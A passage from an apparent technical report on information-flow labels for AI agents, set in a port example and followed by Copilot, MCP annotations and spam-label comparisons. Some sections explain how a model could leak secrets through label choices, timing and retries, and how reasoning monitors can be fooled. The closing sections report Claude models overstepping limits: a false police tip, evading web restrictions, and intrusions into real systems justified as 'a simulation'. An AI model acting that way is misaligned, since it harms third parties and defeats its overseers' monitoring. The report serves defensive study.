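*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) offers a stronger guarantee than explicit secrecy. Its LLMbda calculus is a minimal programming language for writing agents, in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. If a model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

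They also found two leaks in CaMeL. In the first, which Denning discussed in 1976, a program reveals a secret by skipping an assignment, and the system fails to raise the label. The second comes from an ordinary retry loop around CaMeL's interpreter. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the result can reveal one bit, and a program that can retry freely can extract a different bit each time.

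The LLMbda calculus prevents the first leak by stopping some runs that look harmless. In one example, a program tells a model that *x* is false and then, only if a secret is true, tells it to set *x* to true. Marking the conversation Secret at that point would repeat the leak, because the conversation would stay public whenever the secret was false. So the interpreter blocks any message to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

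Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, and a computer has checked the proof. The theorem compares probabilities. Take two possible secrets, and let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that an observer sees outcome *q* under each. The totals can be less than 1, because some runs never produce a result. The theorem guarantees that

Σ max(*μ*(*q*), *ν*(*q*)) ≤ 1, summed over all outcomes *q*

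If every run finishes, this forces the two distributions to be identical. The assistant described earlier posts its berth 7 sentence with 99 per cent probability if the vessel sails on Wednesday and 1 per cent otherwise. If the runs that don't post end normally, the sum is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, and the theorem rules this assistant out. If those runs get stuck, the post is the only outcome, the sum is 0.99, and the theorem allows the assistant.

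An observer who can tell that a run has got stuck may therefore still learn up to one bit from it. Garby and colleagues regard one bit per run as normal for such guarantees, but object to CaMeL's retry loop because each retry can leak another bit. An organisation that runs its assistant every hour also repeats runs, and the theorem does not cover that repetition.

The theorem holds for any model that can be treated as a fixed rule giving the probability of each reply to a conversation, including one that chooses its replies to cause a leak. This makes it much better suited to an untrusted model than the result for FIDES. (Garby and colleagues describe FIDES as having a noninterference theorem for its loop, which is more than Costa and colleagues claim for it.) The labels on the sources must still be correct, and the analysis does not cover timing. It also does not cover secrets that the model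 memorised in training, because the model is the same in both of the cases being compared.

Garby and colleagues' agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off. Turning those checks on roughly halved CaMeL's score. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one of AgentDojo's four settings.

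### Label creep

Because an assistant's label is the join of the labels on everything it has read, it can only stay the same or rise as the assistant reads more. Computer scientists call this label creep, and eventually it gives everything the assistant writes the highest label in the system.

Computed labels quickly become more restrictive as an assistant reads more documents. If 2 per cent of an organisation's documents are Secret and an assistant reads ten at random, its output has an 82 per cent chance of still being labelled Unclassified. After a hundred documents, the chance is 13 per cent. Lists of permitted readers shrink in the same way. If each document is open to a random 90 per cent of the staff, about 12 per cent of the staff may read a report based on twenty documents.

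Reading untrusted content also lowers the trust label, and this was the main drawback in the AgentDojo tests. Turning the checks on cut the plain GPT-4o planner's completion rate from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent on banking tasks and from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent on messaging tasks, because it had usually read something untrusted before it needed to act.

Hiding results slows label creep, but it can leave the planner with less information for its decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The software had hidden the latest transaction's description because the description was untrusted. The planner judged the transaction suspicious from its large amount and changed the password without reading the description. AgentDojo scored this as a success, and it broke no policy, but a person would have read the description first.

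Constant overlabelling also makes the labels less effective. If nearly everything an assistant writes is labelled Secret, people who need to share its work will look for ways around the system.

### Regenerating the answer from fewer sources

An assistant often reads documents that turn out not to matter. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to find the documents that influenced an answer and drop the labels of the rest. Their method has four steps:

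1. Let the model answer using all the documents.
2. For each lower label, keep only the documents at or below it and measure how likely the model would have been to give the same answer.
3. Pick a label for which the answer remains about as likely, and let the model answer again from those documents alone.
4. Release the new answer with the lower label, and discard the original.

They measure likelihood by perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For an answer of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*,

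perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A lower label qualifies if removing the other documents raises the perplexity by no more than a set tolerance, which was 0.2 in their test with agents. Suppose the port assistant is asked whether berth 4 will be free on Tuesday and answers with the single token "no", which has probability 0.95 given all the documents. The perplexity is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the notice lists the berth as closed for repairs, the probability from the notice alone might be 0.90, giving a perplexity of 1.11. The rise is 0.06, so the answer can be Unclassified. If the notice doesn't mention berth 4, the probability might fall to 0.40 and the perplexity rise to 2.5, so the answer stays Secret even though its text is the same.

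It can misjudge which documents mattered, but the error doesn't put secret text into the answer, because the new answer comes from a run that never saw the documents above the answer's label. At worst, the new answer is less useful than the original.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared this with asking the model which documents it had used, which is effectively asking it to label its own output. Each question in their main test came with 14 documents, and the task was to name every smallest set of them that would answer the question.

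| Test | Model | Influence method | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sets of documents found | Llama-2 7B | 86% | 1.6% |
| Exact sets of documents found | Llama-2 70B | 86% | 12.7% |
| Agent chats where a lower label was possible and the method found it | Llama-2 7B | 85% | 45% |
| Agent chats where a lower label was possible and the method found it | Llama-2 70B | 95% | 80% |

The agent figures come from only 20 chats, so 85 per cent means 17 of them. The Llama-2 models date from 2023, and the larger one was much better at naming its own sources, so today's models would probably narrow the gap. Siddiqui and colleagues treat their figures for asking the model as a lower bound, because better prompts might improve them. But however accurate a model becomes, its list of sources doesn't prove what went into the text it has already written, whereas a new answer generated from fewer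 documents can't quote the ones left out.

The method did less well on longer and messier text. In a test with news articles where a lower label was possible, it found that label in 57 per cent of cases with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger. Results depended heavily on the tolerance, and the best setting differed between datasets. The search also needs extra model runs, up to one for every possible combination of labels. An outsider can also prevent the method from finding a lower label by adding distracting text.

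### Does the choice of sources leak?

The safety argument from Siddiqui and colleagues covers the text of the new answer but not the choice of label. The system chooses the label by comparing the new context with an answer based on all the documents, including the secret ones.

Suppose a user without clearance can ask whether berth 4 will be free on a given day, but receives only Unclassified answers. The notice mentions no closures, so an assistant that reads only the notice would say "yes" for every day. The Secret file shows that a vessel will occupy the berth until Wednesday. For Monday and Tuesday, the file changes the answer to "no", so the system finds no label lower than Secret and the user gets no answer. From Thursday on, the file makes no difference and the user gets a "yes". The first day that gets an answer shows when the vessel leaves, and with seven possible days, three well-chosen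 questions are enough to find it.

This leak can happen without any code and without the model intending it. An uncooperative model could leak more, because it writes the original answer. It can make that answer easy or hard to reproduce from the public documents and so control whether a reply goes out, which conveys one bit per question. More labels can carry more information. The test with 14 separately labelled documents allows 16,384 combinations, so a reader who sees the label could receive up to 14 bits with each answer.

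That is still much less than the 200 bits a model might hide in the wording of a 200-token reply, because the second run removes anything the first run hid in its choice of words. The remaining leak may be acceptable if the assistant is honest and its readers can't ask repeated questions, but it isn't if the secret is short and someone keeps asking.

Siddiqui and colleagues mention a simpler procedure for when the system knows in advance what label the output must have. The system can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. For berth 4, it would always answer the public from the notice alone, which prevents this leak.

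## Ways to release information without trusting the model

The join never gives an output a lower label than any of its inputs, so something else has to decide which outputs may go to people with lower clearances. Tracking labels through a model more precisely would help, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls that an open challenge.

Good system design can postpone that decision. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates teams of agents on tasks of up to 20 tool calls and measures the share of calls that introduced a high-sensitivity label or ran under one. The share fell when agents communicated directly instead of through a coordinator, when the team was larger, and when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. Direct links are hard to monitor in large teams, since 5 agents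 have 10 possible links and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal layout for each task left some calls under the high label. The simulation used no language model and had no way to lower a label, so it can't show how much real work would stop.

### One instance per level

The most cautious design never shows secret and public material to the same copy of a model. Proctor and Neumann describe the hardware equivalent, in which each sensitivity level has its own subsystem of machines, unconnected to the others. Users may log in only to subsystems at or below their clearance, and operators can carry public data up to the Secret subsystem by hand. Such a system has no covert channels, so it fails only when people break the procedures.

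The port could run two copies of its assistant, an Unclassified one that sees only the public notice and a Secret one that sees everything. The port then doesn't have to trust the model's labels or goals, because the Unclassified copy has no secret to leak as long as its developers didn't train it on the Secret file. The port still has to trust whoever labelled the sources and whoever moves data between the copies.

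This can require many instances, because every label in use needs its own, and four levels and five compartments make 4 × 2⁵ = 128 possible labels. Proctor and Neumann also warn that complicated manual procedures could lead to frequent accidental disclosure.

Sharing hardware between levels saves money but brings back a leak. For example, a high-level program can send a "one" by using a lot of processor time and a "zero" by using little, while a low-level program measures how busy the processor is. Giving each level fixed time slots closes this channel but leaves the processor idle whenever a level has no work in its slot.

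Fetching public data can also leak information. If the Secret copy requests the notice from the port's website, the request itself sends a message to an outsider. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a command-line shell for agents that treats every web request as outgoing data, because a web address can contain a secret. It is safer for the Unclassified copy to fetch the page and pass it up on a fixed schedule.

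Some designs let the two sides communicate within limits. *L3M* (2026), which introduces a framework for running agents, describes a private agent that can read a project's files but has no network access. It sends questions to a researcher agent that can search the web but can't read the files. Let *S* be the files, *E* everything the researcher sends out and *Z* the public information. If the private agent's questions have a fixed total length of *k* bytes, then

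*I*(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits

where *I* is the information that *E* gives about *S* to somebody who already knows *Z*. However many searches the researcher runs, it can't reveal more about the files than the questions told it. The limit also requires that the timing and number of messages reveal nothing, and L3M does not yet enforce it. For short secrets it gives little protection anyway, since 16 bytes are enough for a 128-bit key.

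### Running the task twice

In 2010, Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, proposed a way to get a similar separation automatically for an ordinary program. With two levels, it works like this:

1. A low run of the program receives the public inputs, with a default value such as a blank in place of each secret input.
2. A high run receives all the inputs.
3. The software sends only the low run's outputs to public channels and only the high run's outputs to secret ones.
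4. When the high run needs a public input, it waits for the low run to obtain it and then reuses it. A user therefore doesn't have to answer the same question twice.

A program can be run once with the secret and once without it, with public readers shown only the output of the run without it. For a simple deterministic language, Devriese and Piessens proved that every program run this way satisfies noninterference, even if an observer times the outputs, as long as the run without the secret never waits for the other. A program that already leaked no secrets behaves as it did before, provided it finishes.

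In most tests on browser programs with two sensitivity levels, doing the runs one after the other at least doubled the running time. Doing them at the same time added 2 to 25 per cent to the running time but used 50 to 100 per cent more memory.

No published system appears to apply the full method to a language-model agent. The closest is the procedure from Siddiqui and colleagues that regenerates an answer from fewer documents. Their system decides whether to release the new answer by comparing it with one based on the secret documents, and that decision can leak information about those documents. Secure multi-execution makes no such comparison and always gives the public the low run's answer, whatever the Secret file contains.

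But that answer may be wrong. If the notice lists no closures, the low run's answer to a ship's captain might be that berth 4 is free on Monday when the naval vessel is still in it. Devriese and Piessens suggest a warning when the two runs disagree, but the port could show it only to cleared staff, because the warning reveals something about the file.

Agents complicate this further because a web search both sends a message and returns a result. Under these rules, the high run can't make the search and has to wait for the low run to make the same one. If the Secret file prompts the assistant to look up tug bookings for Wednesday, the low run may never make that search, and the high run will wait forever. If the model picks words partly at random, the two runs might phrase even a harmless search differently. Devriese and Piessens expect the security argument to hold with random choices, since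 the low run still has no access to the secret, but they don't prove it.

### Restricting answers to a short list

Limiting a model to true-or-false answers prevents it from hiding a message in its wording, as it could in free text. FIDES, the agent system that keeps documents away from its planner, can impose this limit when it queries its quarantined model. Costa and colleagues rank output types by how much information they can carry, from true-or-false values at the lowest, through choices from a fixed list, to free text. The software forces the model to produce a value of the permitted type. A policy can then accept a true-or-false value where it would refuse free text from the same source.

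An answer chosen from *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, and the limits for successive answers add up:

total leak ≤ log₂ *N*₁ + log₂ *N*₂ + … + log₂ *Nₙ*

| Permitted answer | Most it can carry | Most that 40 answers can carry | Answers needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 40 bits | 128 |
| Yes, no or unclear | 1.58 bits | 63 bits | 81 |
| One of 256 options | 8 bits | 320 bits | 16 |

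A missing answer also counts as an option. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the limit for a set *D* of permitted values as log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits per message, where the added 1 allows for an extra outcome such as a rejection. A yes-or-no answer that can also fail has three possible outcomes, so it belongs in the second row. In a design from *L3M*, software turns every failure, timeout or unexpected reply into "unclear", so the recipient sees only three outcomes. Somebody also has to set the list of options before the model reads the secret, or the options themselves could reveal it.

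Forty yes-or-no answers would reveal at most 40 bits of a 128-bit key, leaving at least 2⁸⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. A 40-bit limit therefore protects the key but not the sailing day, which three answers can reveal.

A single budget has to cover all runs combined. *Multi-run security*, by Birgisson and Sabelfeld, shows that a program can meet a common definition of noninterference on each run and still leak an entire secret over many runs. If the port allowed 40 bits a day, a key could leak in four days. Four copies of the assistant, each with its own 40-bit daily budget, could leak it in one day.

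L3M's designers have planned but not yet built a ledger that tracks each kind of secret across agents. One counter records how many bytes of that kind an agent has read, and another records how many bytes it has sent since. The leak can't exceed the smaller total, so an agent that has read 64 secret bytes and then sent two 50-byte messages has leaked at most 64 bytes.

Bits are a poor measure of harm, though. If all seven sailing days are equally likely, a truthful answer to "Does the vessel sail on Wednesday?" reveals only 0.59 bits on average, but one time in seven the answer is "yes", which reveals the whole secret.

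Garby and colleagues raise a different objection to FIDES's exception for small outputs, which is that an auditor looking at one run can't tell whether a released value was an intended exception or a leak. FIDES's own evaluation did not use this exception.

*MNC* (2026) measures how a budget affects task success and leakage when agents exchange private information. Raising the budget to 1.0 on the system's own scale increased task success from 42.1 to 56.7 per cent and reduced the share of cases where the system withheld an answer from 24.6 to 5.2 per cent. Leakage to the strongest attacker rose from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent. Doubling the budget again increased leakage but not success. When tasks depended directly on private evidence, the system did better by handing 41.6 per cent of cases to a trusted intermediary. Task success was then 80.4 per cent, and forbidden information was exposed in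 1.6 per cent of cases. When agents shared the raw data instead, those figures were 86.5 and 58.4 per cent. Using an intermediary requires a justification for trusting it.

### Human and software review

A person who approves each release can judge its meaning, which none of the methods above tries to do. But people tire of approving requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

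A test with dangerous commands is more worrying. According to Hyrax (2026), Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6 per cent), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and people may take more care over a Secret file than over a command. Even so, a system that relied on one tired reviewer would be hard to defend.

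People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. The port could therefore have an officer approve a procedure, such as "answer the public from the notice alone", instead of hundreds of answers.

Software can also cut the number of approval requests. Flowsh asks for approval only when a command's effects would break an information-flow policy. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the check is complete, and it blocks forbidden network requests before they leave because they can't be recalled. The user therefore sees which protected files or destinations are involved, rather than having to guess from the command. Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. On office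 work, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a set of programming tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task, and its completion rate was 9.7 percentage points lower.

A model can do the reviewing instead of a person. In tests of *L3M*, a cheaper model reviewed the agent's shell commands, which added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds per command. Only 2.4 per cent of the reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle, and task success did not change significantly. *L3M* does not treat the reviewer as a security boundary, because its limits on what an agent can do hold without the reviewer.

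In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted gateway decides what to release before the information reaches the model. It withholds protected data and gives the model short summaries that deliberately reveal selected information. In one test under attack, 3.23 per cent of cases still leaked. An untrusted model can pass on anything in those summaries, so security depends on how the gateway writes them.

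Even with review, the assistant can also leak information through its choice of what to propose for release. Reviewers are therefore most useful when they, rather than the assistant, choose what to consider.

### Restrictive defaults and labels that only rise

All these methods need a rule for outputs that arrive with no label or a doubtful one. Flowsh gives an unlabelled file a default label, which an organisation can set to "untrusted, readable only by the user". If its monitor fails to record which files a command opened, Flowsh assumes the command may have read any file and gives the result the highest label. It also deletes any label the command itself has written. With such defaults, an assistant can't make its output less restricted by omitting a label or disrupting the monitor.

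The raise-only rule from the theory of information flow lets the assistant label its own output above *J*, the join of the labels on everything it has read, but not below it. A false label therefore can't give the output a wider audience than *J* allows. If the assistant has read the Secret file and marks a memo Unclassified, the memo stays Secret. If it notices that the sailing date and the berth closures together reveal something Top Secret, it can raise the memo to Top Secret, which the join alone would not do. If it misses this, the memo stays Secret, as it would without self-labeling.

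A label that is too high can still do damage. A planted instruction might lead the assistant to mark a storm warning Top Secret, so that the harbour pilots never see it. One remedy is to let an officer cancel the assistant's proposal and return the output to *J*, the label the system computed, but no lower. That officer needs much less authority than a trusted downgrader, because a mistake can't take the label below *J*.

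The rule is safe only for new outputs. If the assistant could also raise the labels on existing files, it could use Denning's missing-file signal and reveal the sailing day by choosing which of seven public pages to hide.

The assistant can also signal through the timing of its labels. If one officer handles both the assistant's raised labels and requests from the public, the assistant can delay replies to the public by raising many labels at once. This works like the busy-processor channel. Separate staff or fixed reply times would prevent the assistant from signaling this way.

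### What happens to the three outputs

The port's summary, memo and berth 4 answer need different treatment:

| Method | Summary of the public notice | Memo based on both sources | Yes-or-no answer about berth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance per level | The Unclassified copy writes it for the public | The Secret copy writes it for cleared staff | The public gets an answer based on the notice alone |
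| Running the task twice | The public gets the low run's version | Cleared staff get the full memo, and the public gets one without the Secret file | The public's answer ignores the file and may be wrong |
| Short list of answers | Too restrictive, unless prewritten sentences are enough | Too restrictive | Each answer leaks up to 1 bit, so three can reveal the day |
| Review | A reviewer can check the facts but not why the assistant chose them | A reviewer can remove the date, but has to spot what the remaining facts reveal together | A reviewer has to know which source decided the answer |
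| Defaults and the raise-only rule | Secret if the assistant had read the Secret file | Secret or higher | Secret if the assistant had read the Secret file |

A separate Unclassified instance is the best source for anything the public needs regularly, and the raise-only rule suits the rest. Reviewers then have few decisions to make, because they only handle the occasional memo whose contents someone outside the cleared group needs.

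### Unsafe content

Most of this protection disappears when the output's content is dangerous but no input was labeled as sensitive. If a model has learned enough chemistry to describe a nerve agent, every instance of it can do so on every run. Secure multi-execution works by replacing secret inputs with blanks, and here there is no secret input to replace. Separate instances help only if developers keep the dangerous knowledge out of one of them during training.

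Restricting a model to short answers limits how much information it can release. Instructions that compress to 6,000 bits would take at least 6,000 yes-or-no answers to convey. The limit is weaker against an expert who already has most of the instructions, because a single correct "yes" about a reaction temperature might solve the remaining problem.

Review carries over best to screening an assistant's answers for harm, because reviewers judge the content directly. The raise-only rule also applies, with a small change. The assistant's harm flag can stop an answer, but an answer without a flag must still pass a separate check. The matching default is to hold each answer until it passes that check. This delays every harmless reply, and a false alarm blocks it, so the default would be a much greater burden for a public chatbot than for a port office that releases a few documents a day.

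## How self-declared labels have worked in deployed systems

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, uses software to copy sensitivity labels from source material to new content. It doesn't rely on the model to judge how sensitive that content is. This method is close to the join that agent systems such as FIDES compute, but it runs in a product that ordinary office workers use.

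### How Copilot inherits labels

An organisation that uses Microsoft's labels defines its own list, such as "General", "Confidential" and "Highly Confidential", and gives each label a priority number. Employees or automatic rules then label files and emails. According to Microsoft's guidance, content that Copilot creates from a labelled file inherits that file's label, or the highest-priority label if it draws on several files with different labels. Microsoft also says that in Copilot Cowork, the latest response displays the highest-priority label from any data used in the chat. If a chat uses one Highly Confidential file, its later responses therefore carry that label too, which is the label creep that agent researchers complain about.

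The highest-priority label can be less restrictive than the join. Suppose a company has the labels "Confidential, Finance" with priority 6 and "Confidential, Legal" with priority 7, and each restricts access to its own department. A summary that draws on one document of each kind inherits the Legal label, so a lawyer with no access to the finance document could read what the summary took from it. The join would admit only people with access to both documents, but a single ranked list has no label for that combination unless an administrator creates one.

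The rule also varies between programs. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that Copilot's output in Word and Excel takes the document's label, while Copilot in Teams follows the label of the meeting or chat session. In Outlook, users may have to label drafts by hand. Microsoft warns that Copilot Chat doesn't recognise labels on data from outside sources that comes through plugins and connectors. Its guidance for companies that build their own agents notes that each development team will choose its own inheritance rule unless somebody sets a common one.

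An organisation that relies on these rules has to trust whoever labelled the sources and the software that carries the labels along.

### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

Many organisations had set a data loss prevention policy, a rule for how Microsoft's software handles labelled items, to keep Copilot away from confidential emails. In early 2026 the software failed to enforce these policies, and Copilot Chat summarised some of those emails. Willing (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* that the affected messages were in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, though a sent reply often contains the incoming message it answers.

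The labels were accurate and intact. Enforcement failed because of what Microsoft called "a code issue" in an incident report quoted by TechInformed, so even a perfect labeller would not have prevented the failure. Both folders belong to the user's own mailbox, so the direct breach was that Copilot processed text the organisation had told it to leave alone.

The failure came to light through customer reports, which began on 21 January, and Microsoft started its fix in early February, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. The bug was easy to miss, even for someone who writes about administering these products. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recounts how its writer learned that the bug had affected his own organisation only after a reader's comment. Microsoft's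 public incident notices don't disclose when the defect first appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

Office 365 for IT Pros also shows the policy working as it should. After the fix arrived, the author asked Copilot Chat about an invented "Project Bunny", which was the subject of an email he had labelled. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. This refusal still confirmed that the email existed. That is harmless when the person asking owns the mailbox, but where users search one another's files, it would be the same kind of leak as in Williams's example of the bombs on Flight 127.

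### Tools that describe themselves

The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, such as a calendar or a file store. A server supplies the tools, and the AI application, called the client, uses them. Since March 2025 a server has been able to attach annotations to each tool. Four of them are true-or-false labels for whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. The server's author therefore labels the server's own behaviour, and the client decides how to act on those labels.

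A server can claim that a tool only reads files and then use it to delete them, and the protocol's designers knew about this problem. Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it knew it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls every annotation a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server.

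The defaults are sensibly cautious. If a tool has no annotations, the client should assume that it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. A server therefore gains nothing by omitting annotations, and a dishonest server can gain only by giving false reassurance. This suggests that clients should apply the raise-only rule to tools, believing warnings from any server but reassurances only from servers they have reason to trust.

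In practice, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat any server a user has installed as trusted. Installation is weak evidence that a server deserves trust, since a user may install it without looking at its code. The closest thing to a production use of the annotations is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users turn on.

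By March 2026 there were five open proposals to add annotations or something similar. The most relevant, SEP-1913, comes from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI and covers the data that tools return. In the discussion of a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, its author Sam Morrow lists the new fields, which include hints that a result is sensitive, private or possibly malicious, and a record of where it came from. These marks would stay with the data as it moves through a session, and each item in a search result could have its own mark. A client could then refuse to pass data marked private to a tool that reaches the outside world.

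SEP-1913 would give clients the labels that information-flow control needs, but the server would still write them. It would be a clear improvement when servers are honest. The proposal was still a draft in spring 2026, and the Model Context Protocol working group had not yet decided whether to put annotations on tool responses at all. The protocol's maintainers recommend sandboxing or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee. A user would typically discover that a "read-only" hint was false after losing files. There is no public count of how often existing annotations are false, and the protocol has no step that would produce one.

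### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

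*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, in a search that began in July. Software records transcripts regardless of how the model judges its own conduct, so these discoveries didn't depend on the model flagging anything. The operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, also contacted the company.

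Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days, as neither the model nor anyone outside Anthropic reported the problem. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. On 18 July, it submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system sent the notification to spam. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew of the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

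Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes instructions that forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The instructions asked for a kind of self-label, because the model had to decide for itself whether an invented witness statement was destructive. There was no other check on that judgement before the statement reached the police. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

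### "It is only a simulation"

The model's own words were more damaging in a set of more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the first three incidents had detected the intrusions before Anthropic notified them. Outside records therefore didn't reveal these intrusions either.

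In July Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' repeated statements in their written reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on the basis of Claude's statements. Its investigators had rerun the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, starting from various points and altering the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence on its own were much more likely to recognise a real system than the copy doing the task had been.

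"This is a simulation" was in effect a safety label, because it implied that the actions could hurt nobody. It also misled monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning indicated that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours.

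Nobody had asked Mythos 5 for a formal report at the time, so the incident isn't a fair test of confessions. Anthropic also found no attempt to conceal evidence. A model can state the facts correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, as in AISI's hacking tests. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly described its target as a real company, then assumed without checking that the exercise permitted an attack on it. The factual part alone would have given an overseer good reason to stop the run.

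### Spam, ratings and privacy codes

People and firms have labelled their own output for much longer, sometimes against their own interests. Around 2003, several US states required senders of unsolicited email advertising to put "ADV:" in the subject line so that recipients could filter it. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined about 1,000 such messages that year and found the label on only 2 per cent, so a filter that relied on it would have missed the other 98 per cent. These laws did not cover every sender, so compliance among those they did cover may have been somewhat higher.

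In 2005 the commission's report to Congress, *Subject Line Labeling as a Weapon Against Spam*, advised against a national requirement. It expected law-abiding companies to comply and spammers to ignore the rule. Filters would then remove the advertising from honest firms and let the fraudulent kind through, which is the reverse of what anybody wanted. (Two years earlier, the April Fools' standard RFC 3514 had asked attackers to set an "evil bit" in malicious packets so that firewalls could drop them.)

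Voluntary ratings for websites worked poorly because most site owners never labeled their sites. Bodies such as the Internet Content Rating Association let owners answer a questionnaire about nudity, violence and similar content, and turned the answers into a label that browsers could read. With nearly all sites unrated, a parent who turned on the filter could either block most of the web or allow unrated sites and give up most of the protection. A missing label did not show whether a site was suitable for children, just as a missing flag from a model does not show whether its output is sensitive.

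Internet Explorer used to block some cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors, unless the site sent a short code describing its privacy practices. In 2010 Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected these codes from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Some were typing mistakes, but thousands of sites used the same invalid code, which had circulated as a way to stop the browser blocking their cookies. The browser acted on the code without checking it, so site owners learned which code to send. A model rewarded in training for getting its answers past a filter could similarly learn which label gets them through.

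### People and firms as a comparison

The comparison applies directly to the Model Context Protocol, because people and firms write the servers and the annotations. How well it applies to models depends on the kind of failure being considered.

A spammer knows that the message is an advertisement, profits from hiding this and is penalized for admitting it. An uncooperative model, or one whose training penalized flagging, is in a similar position. For a model that tries to label correctly but sometimes misreads a document, the spam figures would be a poor estimate of the error rate, and probably far too pessimistic.

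Developers can also read a model's transcripts, rerun it from the same point with different evidence, as Anthropic did, and retrain it. No regulator had such powers over spammers. But the threat of a fine can deter a firm, and it presumably influenced the senders who complied with the ADV rule. It isn't clear that anything comparable deters a model. A labelling fault in a widely used model is also present in every copy from the day of release, whereas the invalid privacy code spread as thousands of website owners copied it one by one.

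So what carries over is mostly the incentive. The size of its effect in models has to come from experiments on models.

### What incident reports cannot show about rates

None of these incidents yields an error rate for self-labels. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents, nor the number of transcripts reviewed, nor the share of runs affected. Where figures do exist, the choice of denominator changes the answer enormously. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives an unusually clean count, with Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The company's own searches for break-ins look quite different:

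| Source of the count | Runs involved | Out of | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 runs | 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,000 transcripts | 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | 481 million transcripts | 69 million |

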